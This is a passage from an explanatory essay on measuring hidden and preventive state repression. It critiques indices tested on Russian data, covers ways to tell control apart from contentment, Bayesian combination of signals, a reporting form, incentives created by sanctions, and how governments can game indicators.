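The model excludes this country because it assumes that a government must either concede or repress, and cannot simply let people march. The assumptions also guarantee some open repression, because a government would rather openly repress activists whom the public dislikes than concede to them. P therefore cannot be exactly zero. It can be close to zero if nearly all activists are helpful and the government concedes to them, in which case R can rightly be low. It can also be close to zero if the government hides nearly all its repression, or if activists hardly ever organise,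 which the index counts as deterrence.

That last step assumes that someone always has a grievance and would act on it if they faced no repression. Titova and colleagues support this with research on social movements, including a 1977 article that describes discontent as "ever-present". The assumption is reasonable for a large country over several years, but less convincing for every month in a small, prosperous one. A country silenced by repression and a contented one without protests would both score 1.

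Small values of P have nearly the same effect as zero, so excluding zero does not solve the problem. When q is below 0.5, R is at least 1 − P, so a country with open repression on one day in a hundred will score at least 0.99 however the public reacts. The January slides warn against varying q′ and P freely, since both result from the same behaviour by the government and the public. A high score is therefore not evidence that a country fits the model, and researchers need independent evidence of that before they use the formula.

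### Whose repression counts

The second index counts only the repression of helpful activists. It replaces the leading 1 with q:

0.40 − (0.06 ÷ 0.60) × 0.30 = 0.37

Activists would have been helpful on 400 days, and the government conceded on 30 of them, which leaves 370. The score of 0.37 is close to the highest possible score, which is q, or 0.40.

The two indices reflect a dispute about whether a state can use force against activists without repressing them. Earl, Maher and Pan argued in their 2022 review that any movement can be repressed, whatever its cause. In a passage that Titova and colleagues quote, they complain that for many scholars "repression is what happens to the groups you favor", while what happens to groups they dislike is lawful governance. On the other side, the state arguably has a duty to stop activists who threaten bystanders, and a measure of repression should not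 count this against the government.

The choice between the two indices makes a large difference even for a well-behaved government. Suppose activists organise on 80 per cent of days, 40 per cent of activists are helpful, and the government concedes to every helpful activist and openly represses every harmful one. The first index is then 0.68 and the second is 0.08. Most people would think the second describes that government more fairly, as long as the public is right about who is harmful.

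The public may be wrong. If a majority thinks that a religious minority's campaign for equal treatment would harm the country, police could break up all the campaign's meetings without much effect on the second index. A researcher who reports only that index therefore lets majority opinion determine which victims are counted. Titova and colleagues acknowledge that public opinion can differ from human rights standards, and suggest that others may want to build indices on different principles.

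### Russia from 2020 to 2025

Titova and colleagues tested both indices on monthly data from Russia. For q they used the opposition's approval rating in polls by VCIOM, a Russian polling organisation, and for q′ they used the next month's rating. P was the share of the month's days on which the event database ACLED recorded Russian state forces targeting civilians through attacks, abductions, sexual violence or excessive force against protesters. P therefore excludes fines, prosecutions and warnings, such as the warnings police gave to people they stopped in the Moscow metro.

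P tended to rise but stayed below 0.5 in every month. It rose sharply around events such as Alexei Navalny's arrest and the invasion of Ukraine. R stayed close to its maximum throughout, while the second index declined. Titova and colleagues suggest that the public increasingly saw the activists the government was repressing, many of whom opposed the war, as legitimate targets.

Titova and colleagues also compared their annual estimates with three existing indices, each rescaled to 0–1: the Political Terror Scale score based on Amnesty International's reports, V-Dem's civil liberties index, and two Freedom House scores for expression and association. Observed repression rose much like the Freedom House measure and especially the V-Dem index, while R stayed flat. They conclude that Russia may have been about as repressive in 2020 as in 2024 but hid more of its repression, particularly before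 the invasion.

The flat line supports only a weaker claim. If R stays at 0.99 while P rises from 0.15 to 0.35, the share of days with either secret repression or deterrence must have fallen from 0.84 to 0.64. We cannot tell from the index which of the two fell. The government may have hidden less of its repression in 2024, or activists may have organised more often and been caught in public.

### How much of the result comes from the data

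Almost any plausible polls would have put R near 1 for Russia. If 30 per cent of people approve of the opposition, approval falls by two points in a month, and P is 0.3, then R is above 0.99. Even if approval fell by ten points in a month and P were 0.5, R would be 0.93. If approval rises, the formula gives more than 1, and Titova and colleagues cap the result at 1.

A democracy can score just as high. In the table, the democracy's police use excessive force on three days of a 30-day month, and approval of its opposition falls by one point.

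| | Russia-like case | Democracy |
|---|---|---|
| q | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| q′ | 0.28 | 0.44 |
| P | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| R | 0.991 | 0.998 |

Both sets of inputs are invented, but neither is unusual. Opinion about an opposition rarely changes much in a month, and the formula gives any government a high score when the change is small. In the model, an R of 0.99 means that the government concedes to activists about one time in a hundred, which is plausible for Russia. The estimate may therefore be right, but it depends very little on the Russian data.

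The second index has the opposite weakness of following one of its inputs almost exactly. It always equals R minus (1 − q), so when R is about 1, the index is about q. Its decline in Russia therefore shows little more than that VCIOM reported falling approval of the opposition.

The estimate also depends on using days as the unit. If police attack civilians on 9 days of a 30-day month, P is 0.30. If the researcher counts weeks instead and each week had at least one attack, P is 1. In the earlier example, with q at 0.40 and q′ at 0.34, switching from days to weeks would by itself lower R from 0.97 to 0.90. The model describes a single encounter after which people update their beliefs once, but a month of Russian data may contain nine violent days and only one new poll.

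The change between polls is also a poor measure of how people react to repression. Approval might fall because of a military setback, an election, a scandal or sampling error. With 1,600 respondents, the number in a VCIOM survey that The Moscow Times (2018) reported, chance alone can produce a difference of about three points between two months. Titova and colleagues found a correlation of -0.475 between repression in one month and approval of the opposition in the next, which fits the model's prediction that q′ is lower than q. But one series rose and the other fell over the six years, so they would be negatively correlated even if neither affected the other.

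### Polls, fear and propaganda

VCIOM's question differs slightly from the one required for the model. Titova and colleagues recommend asking how likely it is that people's lives would improve if the opposition gained power, while VCIOM asks whether people approve of the opposition. The Moscow Times reported in 2018 that fewer than a third approved of its activities. Someone can disapprove of the opposition's tactics and still expect to be better off if it won. "The opposition" might also mean Navalny's supporters to one respondent and the Communist Party to another. Approval was highest in September 2021, around the time of Communist-led protests over election fraud.

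The pollster, VCIOM, is also under state control. According to The Kyiv Independent's *Russian pollster stops publishing Putin's 'open trust' figures as ratings slide*, by June 2026 it had reportedly stopped publishing responses to an open-ended question about which politicians people trust. In March, fewer than a third of respondents had named Vladimir Putin, whereas more than 70 per cent said they trusted him when asked directly. The gap shows how much the wording of a question matters, and the withdrawal shows that a pollster can stop publishing embarrassing results, but neither shows that VCIOM falsified its ratings of the opposition. Researchers could repeat the analysis with polls from the independent Levada Center, if it has asked a similar question often enough.

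Even when a poll is conducted honestly, some people will hide their views. Suppose that 40 per cent of people privately support the opposition and all of them initially say so, but after a crackdown only 25 per cent of people admit it. The second index would fall from nearly 0.40 to nearly 0.25. Because people had become too afraid to admit their support for activists, the index would show less repression of activists with public support. Titova and colleagues cite evidence that such falsification may be less common than people assume, and techniques such as list experiments can sometimes detect it. But this index needs answers that are comparable from month to month, and the level of fear may change over that time.

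Steering causes a different problem, because people can answer honestly after the government has changed their opinion. Suppose state television spends a year portraying activists as foreign agents, while the police go on exactly as before:

| | Before the campaign | After the campaign |
|---|---|---|
| q | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| q′ | 0.34 | 0.085 |
| P | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| First index | 0.97 | 0.995 |
| Second index | 0.37 | 0.095 |

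The second index falls by about three-quarters, although the police have not changed their behaviour. Successful propaganda would look the same in this index as a government learning to leave good people alone. The falling Russian estimates could partly reflect propaganda, since the state controls most of what Russians see on television.

Smearing activists *after* an arrest distorts the first index too. If q stays at 0.40 but a smear campaign lowers q′ from 0.34 to 0.20, R falls from 0.97 to 0.90. Under the formula, the larger drop in support implies more frequent concessions, even though a more effective smear caused it. Chinese critics charged with non-political crimes lost support on Weibo in this way. Those facing political charges gained support, which makes q′ higher than q, so the formula does not apply to them. Titova and colleagues treat such reversals in their data as noise, but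 some could reflect sympathy for people the police have beaten.

Titova and colleagues concede that the method fails if people's beliefs become too detached from what the government is actually doing. They also assume that people update those beliefs by the standard rules of probability. They show that the formula still holds if the model adds further penalties for open repression, such as sanctions, or lets secrets sometimes leak, but they have not tested it against very different models. For example, a government worried that arrests reveal a movement's existence might also arrest harmless people to confuse the public, which their model does not allow. They call the Russian estimates a proof of concept, not a substantive analysis of the country.

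Better surveys would remove some of these problems. Researchers could tell a random half of respondents about a recent case of repression, then ask everyone the recommended question. The difference between the two halves' answers would measure the reaction to repression much more cleanly than two monthly polls do, although it would still include the effects of any propaganda about the case.

Researchers could also check R without polls, because in the model R is one minus the frequency of concessions, and the public sees every concession. They could count how often the Russian authorities released a prisoner, dropped a building project or withdrew a law after activists organised to demand it. If they found such concessions in 10 per cent of months, monthly R should be about 0.90, and an estimate of 0.99 would be too high.

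## Telling control from contentment and reporting the result

The preventiveness index and the index of total repression both give a contented country without protests the same score as a silenced one. To tell the two apart, researchers have to consider the other reasons people might be quiet and, for each one, find an observation that would distinguish it from control.

| Explanation for quiet | Observation that would favour it over control |
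|---|---|
| Satisfaction | People say the same things in private as in public, and go on saying them when the controls fail |
| Apathy | People ignore uncensored news even after someone has introduced them to it |
| Material benefits | Quiet rises and falls with household incomes, including in places without the controls |
| Poor organisation | People struggle to organise anything, even a football trip |
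| Private channels | Public criticism falls, while encrypted chats and unannounced protests increase |
| Departure of critics | People who stayed criticise as much as before |
| Missing data | A source with different informants records protests that the first one lacks |

Several of these can be true at once, and control can cause most of them. Police who break up unions for ten years will leave workers badly organised. A researcher who finds poor organisation or apathy also has to ask whether it would last if the control ended.

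### When the controls fail

An outage in the police's warning system comes closest to removing the control without changing anything else. If it lasts a few days, contented people will carry on as before, but frightened people may start to speak. The test works only if people know about the outage, since anyone who thinks the system is still working will stay quiet.

Chinese internet users had a similar opportunity in early 2021, before the authorities blocked Clubhouse, an invitation-only audio-chat app. Thousands of them used it to discuss Hong Kong, Taiwan and the camps in Xinjiang, which would normally have got them into trouble on Chinese social media, according to DW's *Clubhouse shows Chinese people's willingness to talk taboos* (2021). For these people, at least, lack of interest does not explain why they had been quiet about such subjects.

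What speakers said on Clubhouse is harder to interpret. DFRLab's *What Clubhouse conversations on Chinese politics tell us about Chinese propaganda* (2021) describes speakers who repeated official arguments, such as the claim that foreign forces were using minority rights to divide China. DFRLab sees this as a sign of propaganda's power. But nationalism is also common in countries with a free press, so some speakers might have held these views without propaganda. Clubhouse users were also probably more liberal than the average Chinese citizen, so the general public may have had less dissent to hide.

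Gaps in censorship can close quickly. During China's protests against Covid controls, The Diplomat's *How Zero COVID Protests Broke Through China's Internet Censorship* (2022) quoted the Harvard professor Tony Saich as saying that the longer an event lasts, the more censors can regain control. Another academic, Elfstrom, pointed out that outsiders see only what gets past the censors. A surge of posts may therefore mean that people are writing more or that censors are deleting less.

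### Apathy and satisfaction

An outage will reveal little if people have no interest in what the controls were hiding. Chen and Yang (2018), in *The Impact of Media Censorship*, ran an experiment with 1,800 university students in Beijing, giving some of them 18 months of free access to tools for bypassing censorship. Nearly half of the students given the tools never used them, and almost none of those who did spent time on blocked foreign news sites. From these results alone, a researcher would have concluded that the students were apathetic.

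But Chen and Yang also encouraged some of the students for four months, with newsletters about foreign websites and small prizes for answering news quizzes. After the encouragement ended, these students still spent more than five times as long on foreign news sites. The newsletters and prizes did not make reading the news any safer, so the students probably hadn't been avoiding it out of fear. Chen and Yang think they had underestimated how valuable uncensored news would be.

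*Does Bypassing Internet Censorship in China Change Individual Beliefs, Attitudes, and Behaviors?*, a summary from Stanford's SCCEI, reports that by the end of the experiment, students newly exposed to uncensored news trusted China's government 21.3 per cent less than unexposed students. Their apathy had been real, but censorship had helped sustain it. Some of it remained after the experiment, since only about 23 per cent of the newly exposed students paid to keep their access. The news also spread slowly. When a student who read foreign news knew about a sensitive event, her roommate was only 12.7 percentage points more likely to answer a question about it correctly. A brief outage in censorship that informs a few thousand people may therefore leave everyone else's opinions unchanged.

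Surveys often provide strong evidence of satisfaction. The China Project's *Do Chinese people support their government?* describes a Harvard study that surveyed more than 31,000 Chinese citizens from 2003 to 2016 and found that people had generally become happier with their government. *Do Chinese Citizens Conceal Opposition to the CCP in Surveys?* also found approval above 90 per cent in response to direct questions, but concluded from two survey experiments that people were hiding opposition out of fear. Both findings could be partly right, because a country can have many sincere supporters as well as many critics who are afraid to say so.

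Changes over time make it easier to tell fear from satisfaction. If a new hospital pleases people, praise for the governor should increase both in public and in private. If public praise jumps just after a wave of arrests while private opinion worsens, fear is the more likely explanation.

### Money and organisation

Extra money can keep people quiet by making them better off or by paying for more police. Andirin and colleagues compared these two explanations using annual data on countries outside the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. When government revenue rose by about 10 per cent, preventiveness was about 1.3 percentage points higher. Economic growth had no clear relationship with preventiveness, though that estimate is imprecise. If rising incomes had made people content, we would expect growth to matter too. Within a country, researchers could compare two neighbouring districts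 that receive the same subsidies when only one has the surveillance system.

Organising skills are easier to check. If a town's fan clubs can fill forty buses for an away match but no union can gather fifty members, the residents know how to organise, and something specific to unions is stopping them. Complaints to a city hotline are also useful because people can make them without an organiser. If residents make thousands of complaints about unpaid wages but hold no meetings about them, satisfaction is unlikely to explain the lack of protest.

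### People who have hidden or left

Dissent may continue in less visible forms. oiip's *When Visibility Becomes a Liability* describes protesters who mask their faces, rotate organisers and spread their actions across times and places. A dataset of large rallies would miss most of this. If people are hiding from the police, the government is still controlling them, but they have lost less speech than a count of public posts would suggest.

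Critics may also have left the country. In *The Democratic Drain*, the political scientist Justin Gest argues that when liberal citizens emigrate, the opposition loses organisers and donors. Suppose 80,000 of a region's 200,000 critics emigrate. Public criticism could fall by 40 per cent even if nobody who stayed had become more cautious. To detect this, researchers need to follow the same people over time instead of comparing yearly totals.

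Gest's *The Democratic Drain Behind Failed Uprisings* reports that emigrants tend to be more supportive of democracy than the people they left behind, so their opinions are a poor guide to opinion at home. Those who know more may also be keener to leave, since the newly exposed students in Beijing were 64 per cent more likely to plan on graduate school abroad. Some emigrants will still be guarded about what they say, because governments threaten exiles too, as Citizen Lab's *How to Combat Transnational Repression* (2026) describes.

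Researchers could instead ask emigrants or visitors what their relatives at home think. West German pollsters did something similar during the Cold War, interviewing people who had visited friends or family in East Germany. However, *Explaining the "accuracy" of proxy-reports on attitudes towards immigrants in Germany* (Jäger, 2005) found that people's reports of others' attitudes matched the answers those others gave rather poorly, possibly because people projected their own opinions.

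### Missing data and later archives

Comparing two sources can show whether a place that appears quiet is just poorly covered. In large Iranian cities, Crisis24 captured 24 per cent of the protests in the experts' data, while GDELT captured 76 per cent. But only 49 per cent of the protests GDELT recorded there matched one in the experts' data, compared with 89 per cent for Crisis24. If Crisis24 records no protests in a city and GDELT records ten, a researcher should read the ten reports before deciding which source is wrong.

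Archives can settle some questions decades later. Titova and colleagues note that truth commissions in Argentina, Brazil and South Africa revealed many acts that the governments had concealed. A police file may show that officers visited the founders of a union, but not how many workers would have joined it without those visits. Researchers can publish dated estimates now and describe the records that would confirm or contradict them, so that others can check the estimates if the archives open.

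### Combining signals

Most of these observations only make control more or less likely. Suppose that 30 of 100 quiet regions are quiet because of control and 70 for other reasons. Suppose also that political posts rise during an outage in 60 per cent of the controlled regions and 20 per cent of the others. The rise would then appear in 18 controlled regions and 14 others, so observing it in a region would raise the probability of control there from 30 per cent to 56 per cent (18 ÷ 32).

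The second signal is a gap between public and private opinion. It appears in 50 per cent of controlled regions and 25 per cent of the others, a factor of 2. If the signals are independent within each group, 9 controlled regions and 3.5 others will show both on average, and the probability rises to 72 per cent. It is quicker to work with odds:

odds of control = (0.30 ÷ 0.70) × 3 × 2 = 2.57

probability = 2.57 ÷ 3.57 = 72 per cent

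If the second signal merely repeats the first, the probability stays at 56 per cent. This happens when two newspapers quote the same exile group, or two indices code the same State Department report. Partial overlap gives a figure in between. The starting probability also matters a great deal:

| Probability of control at the start | Two independent signals | Second signal repeats the first |
|---|---|---|
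| 10% | 40% | 25% |
| 30% | 72% | 56% |
| 50% | 86% | 75% |

Signals can also count against control. If a third signal is three times as likely in an uncontrolled region as in a controlled one, the probability of control falls from 72 per cent to 46 per cent. Ideally, the factors would come from past cases in which archives later showed whether there was control. There are few such cases, so researchers will often have to use judgement and should publish the factors they chose.

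### Why indicators can share a mistake

A latent variable model, such as Fariss's for human rights, estimates the hidden score that best explains how the indicators move together, much as a teacher might estimate a pupil's ability in maths from five tests. It gives more weight to indicators that follow this score closely and attributes unusual results to chance.

That works well if the indicators make different mistakes. In this invented region, three of the four indicators depend on visible violence:

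| Scale of 0 to 100 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| True level of control | 40 | 60 | 80 |
| Arrests | 50 | 30 | 10 |
| Experts' rating of violence | 50 | 30 | 10 |
| News reports of clashes | 50 | 30 | 10 |
| Warnings | 10 | 50 | 90 |
| Average of the four indicators | 40 | 35 | 30 |

The average falls by a quarter while control doubles. A latent variable model could be even more misleading. It would treat the fall shared by three indicators as the trend in control and, unless the researcher prevented it, treat more warnings as a sign of *less* control. Because those three indicators move together so closely, the estimated uncertainty would also be low.

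Adding more indicators of the same kind would not reveal hidden control. If each one has a typical random error of 8 points, averaging 16 of them reduces that error to 2 points. But if all 16 miss the same 20 points of hidden control, their average will too. Researchers need indicators for the region that are based on information collected in another way, such as a household survey about police calls. They can also estimate visible and hidden control separately, so that a fall in one does not cancel out a rise in the other.

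### A form for reporting the result

A single score hides most of these choices, but a short form can show readers what the researchers measured and which parts of the argument are weak. The example covers Eastmark, an invented region where, in January 2025, police began sending warnings about posts.

| Field | Entry for Eastmark, 2025 |
|---|---|
| Quantity measured | Lost speech: public political posts that residents would have written without the warnings |
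| Estimate | 25,000 posts lost a month, out of an expected 85,000 |
| Evidence of purchase | Signed contract |
| Evidence of installation | Acceptance certificate, December 2024 |
| Evidence of use | 340 screenshots of warnings, from 210 people |
| Evidence of political use | Inferred: posts criticising the governor drew warnings, while equally rude posts about a football manager did not |
| Evidence of effect | Posts fell from 100,000 to 60,000 a month, a 40% drop; they fell by 15% in three similar regions without the system |
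| Satisfaction and apathy | Posts rose by a fifth during a four-day outage that local newspapers had reported |
| Departure of critics | 600 residents who stayed all year also posted less |
| Missing data | The platform's own totals match the researchers' count |
| Poor organisation | Unlikely, since people can post alone |
| Not ruled out | A fuel subsidy that began the same month; a move to private chats |
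| Range of uncertainty | 10,000 to 38,000 posts a month; 72% probability that warnings caused most of the loss, or 43% to 86% under other assumptions |
| What would change the finding | Posts recover after the subsidy ends, although warnings continue; posts fall just as much in another region without the system |

The 72 per cent estimate starts from a probability of 30 per cent, then multiplies the odds by 3 for the outage and by 2 for the comparison with other regions. The lowest estimate, 43 per cent, starts from 20 per cent and includes only the outage, because both signals use the same data on posts and may share an error. The highest estimate starts from 50 per cent and includes both signals.

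These figures apply only if the earlier links hold. If the researchers are only 80 per cent sure that the warnings were political, the probability that political warnings caused most of the loss is 0.8 × 0.72, or 58 per cent. If they had no evidence that the warnings were political, they could still report that people who received them wrote fewer posts, but they could not call this repression of dissent.

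The form also limits the headlines a newspaper can justify. On this evidence, it could report that police warnings probably reduced political posting in Eastmark, but not that Eastmark had become the most repressive region in the country, because nobody measured the other regions in the same way.

### What sanctions reward

Governments also read these reports and may change their behaviour to avoid the penalties that follow. Andirin and colleagues studied when the United Nations, the European Union, the United States and other rich countries announced sanctions over human rights or democracy. Such announcements are rare. In months with protests but no sign of prevention or suppression, a country had about a 0.65 per cent chance of new sanctions.

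Suppression in the previous month was associated with an increase of about 80 per cent in that chance, to roughly 1.2 per cent. Prevention was not associated with any increase. The estimates are imprecise. The range for the increase associated with suppression is roughly 18 to 194 per cent, and Andirin and colleagues could not rule out that suppression and prevention had the same effect. New Lines Institute (2026) describes a similar pattern in the treatment of exiles. International institutions and donors have tried to respond to violence against exiles, but host governments have done little about states that revoke activists' citizenship or freeze their assets.

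Andirin and colleagues' model implies that punishing only suppression encourages prevention. In the earlier example, the expected loss from a protest was $5 million, including a 50 per cent chance of a $2 million crackdown, and the government would spend $2 million to close the square if the chance of a protest was above 0.4. Suppose that sanctions raise the cost of a crackdown to $8 million and, for simplicity, that the government would still order one half of the time:

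loss from a protest = 5 + 0.5 × (8 − 2) = $8 million

cutoff = 2 ÷ 8 = 0.25

Preventiveness rises from 0.6 to 0.75. Andirin and colleagues quote a 1960s US State Department report that described Taiwan's government as trying "to avoid any political incident that can be avoided".

Punishing only prevention has the opposite problem. If closing the square costs $4 million and crackdowns still cost $2 million, the cutoff rises to 0.8, so more protests take place and the government suppresses some of them violently. To punish crackdowns without making prevention more attractive, sanctions in the first example would also have to add $1.2 million to the cost of closing the square, since 3.2 ÷ 8 is 0.4.

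Sanctions for shootings can still be worthwhile, because in the model a government orders fewer crackdowns when it faces worse consequences for them. But foreign governments also need evidence that would justify penalizing preventive repression. Direct proof can be enough. In *The Coming Tsunami of Transnational Repression*, Deibert (2026) told a Canadian parliamentary committee that investigations by Citizen Lab had helped trigger litigation and sanctions. Deibert directs the Toronto research group, whose subjects include covert surveillance and online censorship.

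### How governments can game an indicator

Once an indicator affects aid or sanctions, a government can try to improve its score without giving people more freedom. Titova and colleagues point to research on election monitoring, in which some governments moved their fraud elsewhere or changed methods, and some invited extra observers to dilute critical reports.

The monthly preventiveness index would be especially easy to game, because one announced protest is enough for the best score. A government could let beekeepers march once a month and keep blocking everyone else's protests. If researchers counted text messages, the police could telephone people instead. If they counted critical posts, officials could write some mild ones under false names.

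Researchers can make this harder by publishing their rules but keeping the sample secret until they have collected the data. For example, they could pick 40 towns at random each year, leave the list with a university abroad, and release it with the results. They should also use indicators that are hard to improve at the same time. The beekeepers' march would improve the index, but it would not reduce the number of people who tell a survey that the police have called them. If only the published indicator improves, gaming is a plausible explanation.

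### Accusing a government on inference alone

A monitor may also accuse a government that has done nothing wrong. Suppose it names every region where the probability of control is at least 72 per cent. If every region named is at exactly 72 per cent and the estimates are accurate, about 28 of every 100 accusations will be false. The consequences can be serious. Titova and colleagues cite research showing that the World Bank gave less aid to countries that the UN's human rights body had shamed. False accusations also help guilty governments, which can use them to discredit better-documented reports.

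The standard of proof should depend on what action the finding would support. A 40 per cent probability of repression may be enough to send a researcher to a region, but cutting its aid should require much stronger evidence, including documented acts. If researchers used inference only to decide where to investigate, and accused a government only after documenting at least one act, they would protect innocent governments but also reward those that are best at hiding what they do.

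Between those two steps, a monitor can publish the unexplained pattern and ask the government questions whose answers can be checked. It might ask Eastmark's police how many warnings they sent in 2025, under which law, and for what kinds of posts. A detailed reply could clear the police or give researchers something to test, but silence would prove little. The questions should draw on facts that hundreds of people know, so the police cannot use them to identify who supplied the screenshots.
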